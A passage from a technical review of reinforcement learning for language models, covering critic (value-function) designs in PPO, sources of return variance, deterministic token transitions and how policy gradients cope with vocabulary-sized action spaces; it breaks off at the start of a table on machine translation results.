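Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, called that problem value flattening. They sampled continuations from many points in a response and found that the chance of success often rises or falls sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

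Wang and colleagues found much the same with a cruder test, which checked only whether the critic's prediction moved in the right direction between two points. The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the model made a false claim that cut its chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose slightly.

Li and colleagues trace part of the flatness to the critic's loss. With λ = 1 and a single reward $R$ at the end, the critic has the same target at every token. For predictions $v_1,\dots,v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the squared error splits into

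$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any variation adds to the loss. The problem is worse because neighbouring tokens have almost identical prefixes and so produce almost identical gradients. Each response therefore contributes thousands of near-copies of the same update.

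The formula can't be the whole explanation. *Start Classifying* (2026) defends the ordinary loss by pointing out that, over many responses, squared error is lowest when each prediction equals the true chance of success. A critic with enough data and capacity should therefore learn the jumps. The variance term explains why a critic can easily get stuck making flat predictions.

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The critic still predicts a value at every token. Training it this way reduced its error at the three points by 36%, 11% and 21%. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.57% on seven mathematics benchmarks with SP³O, compared with 37.60% with ordinary PPO.

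The placement of the points mattered a great deal. With three randomly placed points, the average was 36.59%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points also free most tokens from the variance penalty, so freeing tokens did not produce the gain by itself. Spacing the points and covering the end of the response seem to have been essential. Without the fourth point, the average was 44.10% and the model repeated itself much more.

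### Changing what the critic outputs

TPPO changes the form of the prediction instead. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value of a prefix is the probability of success, and each new token is a piece of evidence about it. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) = \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)},$$

where $\operatorname{logit} V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$ is the log-odds of success. For example, suppose the chance of success is 60%, which is odds of 1.5, and the next token is four times as likely in responses that end correctly as in those that don't. The odds rise to 6, and the chance of success to 86%.

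An ordinary critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. TPPO's critic instead outputs one number per token, and the running total of these numbers is the log-odds. The critic learns from the final outcome alone, with no extra sampling. Wang and colleagues report that TPPO scores 41.6% with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 34.6% for PPO, and 45.9% with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 37.5% for PPO.

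It is less clear that the critic improved for the intended reason. When trained on the same frozen policy, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for an ordinary design with the same loss. Since TPPO's critic was still wrong about nearly half of the changes, it is unlikely to account for the eight-point gain on its own.

Some of the gain may come from more accurate values overall, since TPPO's errors were smaller at every position tested. TPPO's predictions also always stay between 0 and 1. An ordinary critic can predict a value above 1, which makes the advantage of a correct answer negative. Giving the ordinary critic a bounded output and TPPO's loss improved on PPO but did not match TPPO.

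*Start Classifying* also changes the critic's output. Its critic spreads probability over 101 possible values and trains against a smoothed target, so small errors are penalized less than large ones. PPO uses the mean of that distribution as the value and is otherwise unchanged. On five difficult mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.74% with this critic and 15.88% with an ordinary one. The gap was larger for the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, at 48.06% and 38.48%. That share was 40.74% before any reinforcement learning, so PPO with the ordinary critic had reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

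The two papers report different results for simpler changes to the loss. In TPPO's experiments, treating the value as the probability of a yes-or-no outcome helped even with the ordinary design. In *Start Classifying*, a critic of that kind averaged 15.50%, slightly below the ordinary critic, but it increased the share of problems solved at least once.

### A critic that reasons

Shan and colleagues argue that the ordinary critic fails because it has to evaluate a half-finished solution in one pass through the network. Computer scientists widely believe that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve many polynomial-time problems in one pass, and some value functions are among the hardest of those problems. If this limit holds critics back, a larger critic should not help much. Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed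 policy, ten times at each size. The error hardly changed with size and varied widely between runs.

GenAC, the proposed alternative, is a language model that reasons in writing about a partial solution and then scores it from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. Even GPT-5 estimated these values poorly without training for the task. With the same prompt, it had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

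The generative critic was also better at comparing steps. It picked the best of eight candidates 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing. The policy's gain was smaller. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.90% across six benchmarks after training with GenAC, about 1.5 points above VC-PPO. Most of that improvement came from two benchmarks, and GRPO did slightly better than GenAC on AIME 2025.

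The complexity argument concerns the hardest possible value functions, and the problems used in training may be far easier. SP³O, TPPO and *Start Classifying* all improved critics that still estimate value in one forward pass, so much of the problem must come from how the critic is trained. Both explanations can be true, since better training may improve a one-pass critic until its limited computation holds it back.

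### A critic that sees the answer

The critic is only needed during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues give it the correct answer, or the other responses to the same prompt along with their rewards, and call the result a privileged value function. With λ = 1, it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the extra information does not depend on the token being evaluated. This condition allows a reference solution but rules out the response's own later tokens and its final reward.

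The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct on reasoning puzzles, predicting program inputs or outputs, and Sudoku played one cell at a time. The privileged critic, which has access to the solution, earned the highest reward in every setting. An ordinary critic beat the group average on the puzzles but did slightly worse than it on the programs and clearly worse on Sudoku. An ordinary critic more or less has to solve a half-filled grid to value it, whereas the privileged critic can compare the grid with the solution. Because λ was 1 throughout, the gains came entirely from lower noise, which is more evidence that noise limits methods without a good critic.

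A poorly trained critic can be a worse baseline than the group average, especially early in training. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore propose a mixed baseline called TETHER:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i^{\text{group}} + \rho\, V(s_{i,t}).$$

Here $b_i^{\text{group}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero and changes according to how well each part predicted recent rewards. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It also beat the group average on the puzzles and on formal proofs, and did worse than it only on Sudoku.

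Sudoku also had the highest final $\rho$, even though the ordinary critic alone had done worst there, so the critic evidently became useful eventually. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that relying on it too early slowed the policy's initial progress and that the policy never caught up.

### How much the repairs gain

Several of these papers compare three methods on the same model: one without a critic, PPO with an ordinary critic, and PPO with a repaired critic. The table gives average accuracy in mathematics. Training data and benchmarks differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

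| Repair | Model | No critic | Ordinary critic | Repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning critic (GenAC) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.22 | 50.39 | 51.90 |
| Sparse training (SP³O) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.26 | 37.60 | 45.57 |
| Sparse training (SP³O) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.91 | 48.50 | 50.51 |
| Running total (TPPO) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Running total (TPPO) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
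| Distribution over values | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.00 | 15.88 | 18.74 |

The method without a critic is GRPO in the first five rows and DAPO in the last. The ordinary critic in the GenAC row is VC-PPO's.

In every row, the ordinary critic scores within two points of the method without one. This fits VinePPO's finding that such a critic ranks possible next steps little better than chance. It also supports the advice in *Back to Basics* to drop the critic, though for a different reason. Even where the returns are noisy, dropping the ordinary critic makes little difference because it predicts poorly.

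The repaired critics all perform better, but how much better is uncertain. SP³O and TPPO started from the same Qwen3-8B-Base model and were tested on nearly the same seven benchmarks. Ordinary PPO scored 48.50% in the SP³O experiments, which is higher than TPPO's 45.9% in its own. The training problems differed, so these scores can't rank the two methods, but they show that the training setup can matter more than the repair. Some of TPPO's eight-point gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline. The PPO run in *Back to Basics* may have been a weak baseline too.

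### Memory, compute and the price of a sample

A critic can improve the score per training step without being worth the extra resources. GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO. SP³O and TPPO add little overhead to PPO, but they still need the second network. Venkatraman and colleagues gave each method the same number of responses but not the same compute, so their critics used extra hardware that GRPO could have used to generate more samples.

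More samples are not free of drawbacks, though. With several responses per prompt, training has to wait for the slowest one. Larger groups also leave room for fewer prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, work out what this does to the gradient. If a batch contains $B$ responses, with $m$ for each prompt, then for a given baseline the covariance of the gradient is

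$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

The first term comes from differences among responses to the same prompt, and the second from differences among prompts. At a fixed $B$, the gradient is least noisy when every response answers a different prompt. A method with a critic can train this way, but GRPO can't, because it needs several responses to the same prompt to compare.

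Choi and colleagues found a way to get a baseline with much less compute. While the policy generates a response, its hidden states already contain signs of whether the response will succeed. A linear regression on those states and the entropy of the tokens predicted the success rate on a prompt about as well as a separate critic the size of the policy. To avoid bias, they sample two responses per prompt and compute the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other. With equal compute, this method beat DAPO when training models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on a mix of six subjects.

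The regression gives every token in a response the same baseline, so it replaces the group average but doesn't help assign credit among the tokens within a response. It still weakens one argument for a full-size critic, because a developer who only wants to train on more prompts can do so without a second language model.

A critic makes the most sense when each attempt uses a lot of computing time. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, some of which took more than 300 tool calls. One batch of attempts used hundreds of hours of sandbox time, so they made a single attempt per task and relied on a critic for the baseline. They warm-started the critic by giving it some training before the policy depended on it, and set its learning rate to 30 times the policy's. PPO raised the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench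 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%.

This result can't be attributed to the critic alone. The reward counted how many of a task's checks the model passed, and an earlier attempt with a pass-or-fail reward never beat the supervised starting model. Yang and colleagues also warn that a well-calibrated critic does not guarantee a better policy. The critic added a lot of computation, since it was a second 122-billion-parameter network that had to alternate with the policy on the same hardware. A group baseline would have avoided the second network but required at least one more attempt at every task, each in its own sandbox.

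## What follows from deterministic token transitions?

In plain text generation, the next state depends only on the token the model picks. *Back to Basics* concluded from this that training can treat a whole response as a single action. T1's agents, by contrast, worked in a live terminal, where the next state depends on a machine outside the model.

The tasks in the 2017 PPO paper also had almost no environment noise, so deterministic transitions do not set language models apart from them. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) points out that the standard Atari games are deterministic after a randomly chosen start, and that the MuJoCo simulator is deterministic given its initial state. If a language model's returns are less noisy than the returns in those tasks, the difference must come from the policy or the reward.

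### Three sources of variance

A return can vary because the environment responds randomly, because the policy samples its actions, or because the grader gives the same outcome different scores. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, separates the first two by splitting the variance at each step:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_t\mid s_t)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a_t}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{s_{t+1}}(r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1}))\big]}_{\text{environment}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{a_t}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{policy}}+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

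The last term splits in the same way at every later step. The environment term is zero because appending a token leads to only one possible next state. Li assumes that the finished text determines the reward. If the grader is random, the variance of its scores for a given text adds to the total.

Suppose a model answers a problem with two tokens. The first token picks method A or method B with equal probability. The second gives the answer, which is right 90% of the time after A and 30% after B, so the model succeeds 60% of the time. The table splits the variance of the reward for this case and two variants. In the first variant, an outside tool breaks down after the first token in 20% of attempts, and those attempts fail. In the second, there is no tool, but the checker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time.

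| Source of variance | Plain text | Unreliable tool | Unreliable checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Second token | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| Environment | 0 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Grader | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Total | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.244 |

In the plain case, the first token moves the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 if it is A or 0.3 if it is B, which contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance. The second token contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 after A and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 after B, or 0.15 on average.

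The three totals are almost equal. A pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $q$ always has variance $q(1-q)$, whatever makes the outcome uncertain. Deterministic transitions therefore don't reduce the variance of such a return, but with a reliable checker, they do mean that all of it comes from the model's own choices. Li argues that this variance measures how much the choices matter, and that suppressing all of it would also destroy the learning signal.

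How much noise the grader adds depends on the task. A program that compares a number with the known answer adds none. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, combines six scores. Three are nearly deterministic, while the scores from a language model acting as judge vary with a standard deviation of about 0.10. *Back to Basics* tested the effect of noise by adding it at random to a reward model's output. This lowered RLOO's reward, but much less than RAFT's. RAFT trains only on the top-scoring response to each prompt, so it depends on the grader ranking that response correctly.

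The policy's sampling can also make gradients noisy without affecting the return. A model can word the same decision in many ways, and each wording produces a different gradient. *RLiD* (2026) measured this in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For a trained model that wrote out its reasoning before each move, 94% of the squared gradient, weighted by the advantage, came from differences in wording among responses that chose the same move. The share was 9% for a model trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, because that model nearly always chose the same action.

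### What a correct critic could do

In a deterministic environment, the action determines the next state, so $Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The advantage is therefore

$$A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is exactly GAE's one-step estimate $\delta_t$. With a correct critic, PPO could set $\lambda = 0$ and get advantages with neither bias nor noise.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that in this case the advantages along an episode add up to the return minus the value of the starting state. If the model in the example picks method B and still gets the right answer, the first token has an advantage of −0.3 and the second +0.7, which add up to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A group baseline of 0.6 would give both tokens +0.4, so this sample would reinforce the choice of the worse method.

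With random transitions, $\delta_t$ equals the advantage only on average. In the unreliable-tool variant, method A has an advantage of 0.24, but even with a perfect critic, $\delta_t$ is 0.42 when the tool works and −0.48 when it breaks. Pan and Schölkopf call the difference between $\delta_t$ and the advantage "luck", and improving the critic cannot remove it from this estimate.

Determinism therefore makes a correct critic more useful and is no reason to drop it. Li's analysis shows how much noise such a critic could remove. With rewards between 0 and 1, an advantage has magnitude at most $1-\pi(a\mid s)$, so a token that the model picks with 99.9% probability has an advantage of at most 0.001. GRPO often gives such tokens an advantage of 1 or more, nearly all of which is noise.

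Li also calculates how many continuations a learner must sample to estimate an advantage. Suppose a solution requires a series of decisions, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake makes the solution fail. To estimate the advantage of a correct decision with an error no larger than the advantage, the learner needs about 720 continuations if 20 decisions remain and about 19,000 if 50 remain. Restarting from the decision does not remove this requirement, because a continuation still succeeds only if it gets every remaining decision right.

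A critic can avoid it by learning each value from the next one, but only if its errors are small relative to the values, which are tiny early in a long solution. Li therefore recommends predicting the logarithm of the value. The argument is purely theoretical and assumes that no mistake can be repaired. TPPO's critic is an approximate test of the argument, because log-odds and log-values are nearly equal when success is unlikely.

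### Discounting and restarts

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. Responses end, so they don't need a discount for this, whether or not their transitions are deterministic. A discount can also encode a preference for brevity. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that with $\gamma = 1$ a correct response of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300, while a smaller $\gamma$ favours the shorter one. The $\gamma$ of 0.99 used for robots would be extreme here, shrinking a reward 1,000 tokens away to about 0.00004 of its size. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), several RLHF programs still set $\gamma$ slightly below 1 inside GAE to reduce variance, but leave the final reward undiscounted.

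In text generation, the transition rule is known to the learner as well as deterministic, and a state can be stored as a string. The learner can therefore restart from any prefix as many times as needed, as VinePPO does to estimate values. Sun and van der Schaar list the transitions of Atari games and simulated walking robots as unknown to the learner. By this classification, text generation is closer to board games such as Go, where programs can use the known rules to plan ahead.

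### When a whole response counts as one action

*Back to Basics* argued that when transitions are deterministic and there is no meaningful reward before the end, text generation reduces to a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the whole response is the action. When every token shares the same return, the REINFORCE update is the same whether each token or the whole response counts as the action. This would also hold with random transitions, because transition probabilities drop out of the policy gradient. Determinism matters because it lets the model's tokens alone determine the finished text. If a tool's reply arrives halfway through, the best continuation depends on that reply, so the model needs a strategy that covers the possible replies rather than a fixed string of tokens.

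Any deterministic game with a fixed start can likewise be turned into a bandit by treating each possible sequence of moves as one option, but this does not make the game easy. Laidlaw and colleagues consider a game with $A$ actions, $T$ steps and only one rewarded sequence. In the worst case, a learner has to try about half of the $A^T$ sequences to have an even chance of finding it. With four actions and ten steps, that is about 524,000 episodes.

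"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" reports exact solutions for 155 deterministic games and grid worlds. PPO found an optimal policy within five million timesteps in 95 of them and failed to do so in the other 60. None of these environments had random transitions, so randomness in the transitions can't explain the 60 failures.

The bandit view is harmless if the only reward comes at the end, no new information arrives during generation, and the learner would give every token the same credit anyway. With intermediate rewards, the whole-response update also credits late tokens for rewards the model earned before writing them. Even with a single final reward, the bandit view can't assign credit to individual states. The proof in *ResT* (2025) allows a different baseline at every token, whereas a bandit learner can use only a baseline for the prompt.

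In *Back to Basics*, treating each whole response as a single action (the bandit view) worked at least as well as treating each token as an action. The experiments limited the context to 512 tokens and included no intermediate rewards, which the paper lists as a limitation. On longer mathematical solutions, VinePPO improved accuracy by estimating a separate value for each reasoning step. The bandit view describes the goal and the average gradient correctly in both cases, but on the longer problems it discards information that would speed up learning.

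### Reading logits as values

In RLHF with PPO, the reward model scores whole responses, while the critic predicts a value at every token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set out to remove this mismatch in *From r to Q* by working at the token level throughout.

They start from the usual RLHF objective, which is reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The policy that maximises it has the form

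$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

This is a softmax, the same function that turns a language model's logits into probabilities. One can therefore take the logits of any language model as $Q^*$, with $\beta$ as the sampling temperature, and the model is then optimal for some reward. Deterministic transitions make it possible to work out which one. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, then

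$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The result does not mean that a pretrained model's logits reveal its chance of solving a problem. Adding 100 to every logit in a state raises $V^*$ by 100 but leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The reward for which the model is optimal may also be erratic and unrelated to what anyone wants.

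The main use of the result is to explain direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Rafailov and other researchers derived DPO in 2023 by treating each response as one action. Summing the equation above over the tokens in a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^*$ of the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so $V^*$ cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. DPO's loss is therefore the same whether the action is a token or a response.

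Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether DPO assigns credit to individual tokens in practice. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The false tokens stood out in the log-ratio between the DPO model and its reference, although DPO had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This was a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often errors stand out this way.

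Searching for more probable responses, by keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of one, raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five produced much longer summaries and lower win rates.

*Q♯* (2025) uses determinism to simplify the values themselves. Normally, the value of a state under the best policy depends on the best choices in all later states, so a learner has to improve its estimates round by round. With deterministic transitions and a KL penalty, repeated substitution gives

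$$V^*(s)=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\big],$$

where $R$ is the final reward of a response sampled from the frozen reference policy. A critic can learn this quantity from a fixed target.

In the two-token example, with the original model as the reference and $\beta = 0.5$, the best penalised policy succeeds with probability $0.6e^2/(0.6e^2+0.4)$, or 92%. We can calculate this knowing only that the reference succeeds 60% of the time. This shortcut fails when transitions are random, because the formula also raises the probability of lucky outcomes that no policy can control, such as a tool happening not to break.

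### Optimal choices from a random policy

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye et al., 2025) proves that a model is optimal if it always picks the next token with the highest value under a policy that gives every token the same probability.

The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, a limited response length, a single final reward with only two possible values, and a tree of texts in which each text has exactly one predecessor. After a given token, a random policy has some chance of success if and only if at least one correct solution can still be reached. Choosing the highest-valued token at every step therefore keeps a correct solution reachable and eventually produces one.

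Choosing the token with the highest value under a random policy can fail when answers earn partial credit or transitions are random. For partial credit, suppose one token leads to rewards of 1 or 0, depending on later choices, while another always leads to 0.6. The random policy's values are 0.5 and 0.6, so the greedy choice rules out a perfect score. For random transitions, suppose a coin flip decides success after one token, while after another the model must pick the one correct option out of three. The random policy's values are 1/2 and 1/3, so the greedy model picks the coin flip, although it could succeed every time by choosing the other token and then the correct option.

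Laidlaw and colleagues had already found that always taking the action with the highest value under a random policy was optimal in 104 of their 155 environments, whose rewards were often more complicated. PPO solved 80 of those 104, but only 15 of the other 51.

Even where the theorem holds, no one can measure these values for a language model. If only one 100-token continuation is correct and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, choosing tokens at random produces it with probability about $10^{-450}$. ROVER, the practical algorithm from He and colleagues, therefore differs greatly from the theorem. It samples responses from the current model and represents a token's value by the change in its log-probability since the latest batch. The training target for that value is the response's reward, minus the group average, plus the mean value of all possible next tokens.

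With ROVER, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 41.1% for DAPO (the best of the other methods) and 38.2% for PPO. On the three hardest benchmarks, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 16.8 percentage points higher with ROVER than with the best other method. The gain in average accuracy was much smaller for the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 36.5% with ROVER and 35.3% with GRPO.

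ROVER may work mainly because it preserves variety, so these scores do not show that the theorem explains the improvement. When He and colleagues removed the mean value of the next tokens from the target, entropy and response length collapsed, and the share of problems solved in repeated attempts fell sharply. That mean falls when training has pushed down the probabilities of most tokens in the next state, so including it discourages the policy from narrowing. He and colleagues tested ROVER only on mathematics, an arithmetic puzzle and one science benchmark, and they warn that tool calls and intermediate feedback may violate its assumptions.

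### Tools, users and changing websites

An agent's text is deterministic only until it ends its turn. A tool, a user or a website then adds text that the model did not choose. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show what this does to the reading of logits as values. With random transitions, the reward becomes

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big].$$

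The last term averages over possible replies, but the next step starts from the reply that actually arrived. The values no longer cancel along the episode, so one can't recover the reward from the two models' probabilities. The log-ratio still equals the optimal advantage, because an advantage already averages over the environment's possible replies. Oh and colleagues call this quantity the progress advantage.

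The experiments used the score to choose among eight attempts at a task, predict whether an attempt would succeed and find the step where it went wrong. Across five benchmarks and four model families, the score consistently beat those based on the model's confidence. However, the theory holds only for a fully optimised policy, and the best way of combining token scores was chosen separately for each task.

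The extension to methods that use clipping instead of a KL penalty is also doubtful, because it assumes that clipping keeps every probability close to the reference policy's. But PPO clips relative to the policy that sampled the latest batch, and that policy can move far from the reference over many updates.

When PPO is used to train an agent, the loss has to leave out tokens that came from the environment, since they are transitions and not the policy's actions. Credit assignment gets harder because an action's result may appear only after a long interaction, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Attempts at the same task can also receive different replies from the environment, so a group baseline may give one attempt a higher advantage than another because of luck.

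In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO and PPO on Sokoban and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. GRPO often collapsed abruptly on both, especially when a Qwen3 model wrote long reasoning. PPO was more stable. Their turn-level version improved on token-level PPO by treating each complete turn as one action, with one value and one advantage. They argue that a token-level critic struggles because most transitions add one token, while a few add a whole block of outside text. The turn-level version needs no extra computation.

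These experiments support using a critic over many turns, but they don't isolate the effect of randomness. Sokoban's moves have fixed results, so GRPO's failures there must have other causes, such as long episodes or some turns affecting the outcome more than others. Li notes in *The Variance of Thought* that separating luck from the quality of an action would require repeating the same action from the same state many times. A learner can do that in a simulator, but Oh and colleagues point out that real agents also send emails and delete files, which restarting can't undo.

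## How well can policy gradients learn over a vocabulary-sized action space?

The Atari games in the 2017 PPO tests offered at most 18 actions, while a language model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Supervised learning works well with so many options because the training text provides the right token at every position. A policy gradient method only gets a score for the token it sampled, so it learns nothing directly about a better token until the policy samples it.

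In supervised training, the number of output options can matter very little. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) trained small models to predict text byte by byte, then added output classes that were never correct. Going from 256 classes to 4,096 left the validation loss at about 2.26. The extra classes would hinder a policy gradient starting from random weights, because it would sample a given correct byte about once in 4,096 attempts instead of once in 256.

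### The expected update

An update scales the logit gradient $e_y - p$ by the learning rate $\alpha$ and the advantage $A_y$ of the sampled token $y$, so the logit of each token $v$ changes by

$$\Delta z_v = \alpha A_y\,(\mathbb{1}[v=y] - p_v),$$

as *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest. Averaging over everything the model might have sampled gives the expected change for a particular token $a$:

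$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_a] = \alpha\sum_y p_y A_y\,(\mathbb{1}[a=y]-p_a) = \alpha\,p_a A_a - \alpha\,p_a\sum_y p_y A_y = \alpha\,p_a A_a.$$

The last sum is zero because advantages average to zero under the policy. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for many states, which adds a factor for how often the policy visits each state.

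The update in this formula depends on the token's own probability, not on the size of the vocabulary. If a token has probability 0.0001 and earns a reward of 1 while every other token earns 0, the expected update to its logit is about $0.0001\alpha$. Supervised learning would raise the logit by almost $\alpha$, 10,000 times as much.

Policy gradients are slower than supervised learning here only because the policy rarely samples the good token. When it does, the update is as large as in supervised learning, but this happens only once in 10,000 samples on average. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples won't include the token, and a group of 16 samples includes it 0.16% of the time. If a single wrong token holds the rest of the probability and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, the expected updates take about 50,000 steps to bring the good token to 50%, compared with about 50 steps for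 supervised learning.

A good token also has to compete with mediocre ones that start out more probable. Mei and colleagues consider three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% converges quickly. But if the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best action's probability grows faster, because its expected update is $0.038\alpha$, compared with $0.0085\alpha$ for the best action. As the policy's average reward approaches 0.9, the best action's advantage shrinks to 0.1, which slows its learning further.

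For a one-step problem with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward after $t$ updates is at most

$$\frac{5}{c^2 t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. A policy that starts uniform over $K$ actions has $c \ge 1/K$, so the bound is $5K^2/t$. That is $1{,}620/t$ for 18 joystick actions and about 5 billion$/t$ for 32,000 tokens. If the best token starts at 30% and never falls below that, the bound is $56/t$ for any vocabulary. These are upper limits, so actual learning can be much faster.

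A small action space does not guarantee fast learning either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a decision problem with only three actions on which softmax policy gradient can take exponential time to converge, even with exact gradients and a favourable start (*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*).

### The dispute over machine translation

Before the current wave of language models, researchers used policy gradients to fine-tune translation systems. The usual reward was BLEU, which scores a translation by how many word sequences it shares with a human reference. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that this fine-tuning was likely to help only where the pretrained model was already nearly right.

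"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" simulated the output layer of a translation model, a softmax over 30,715 tokens, with starting logits taken from a real system. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that started out most probable earned 1, and all others earned 0. REINFORCE made the best token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the paper's estimate of the length of a real training run. In the real system, when the model's top choice was wrong, the correct token was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

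Choshen and colleagues trained a German-to-English model with REINFORCE, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score reached 30.72.

Choshen et al. (2020) suspected that part of the improvement from reinforcement learning in machine translation came from the peakiness effect, in which REINFORCE makes already probable tokens more probable regardless of their reward. With a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, every update raises the probability of the sampled token. If the top token has probability 0.9, nine steps out of ten raise its logit by $0.1\alpha$ and one in ten lowers it by $0.9\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The average change is zero, but a typical step sharpens the distribution, which makes the policy more likely to sample the same token next time. In their simulation, one step with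 a constant reward reduced the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

The group averages in RLOO and GRPO remove this effect by subtracting a baseline equal to the constant reward. Informative rewards can still sharpen the policy. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a token reduces entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the current entropy, and increases entropy if it is below. At an entropy of 1 nat, the threshold is about 37%.

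Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that rewards do matter when the model has something to learn from them. They trained two German-to-English models on IWSLT14, a dataset of translated talks. One had been pretrained on that dataset and the other on WMT15, so the talks were a new domain for the second.

They also tested minimum risk training, which samples several translations of a sentence and weighs them against one another. Like a group baseline, it can lower the probability of the worse translations. The table shows BLEU scores.

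| Training on IWSLT14 | Familiar domain | New domain |
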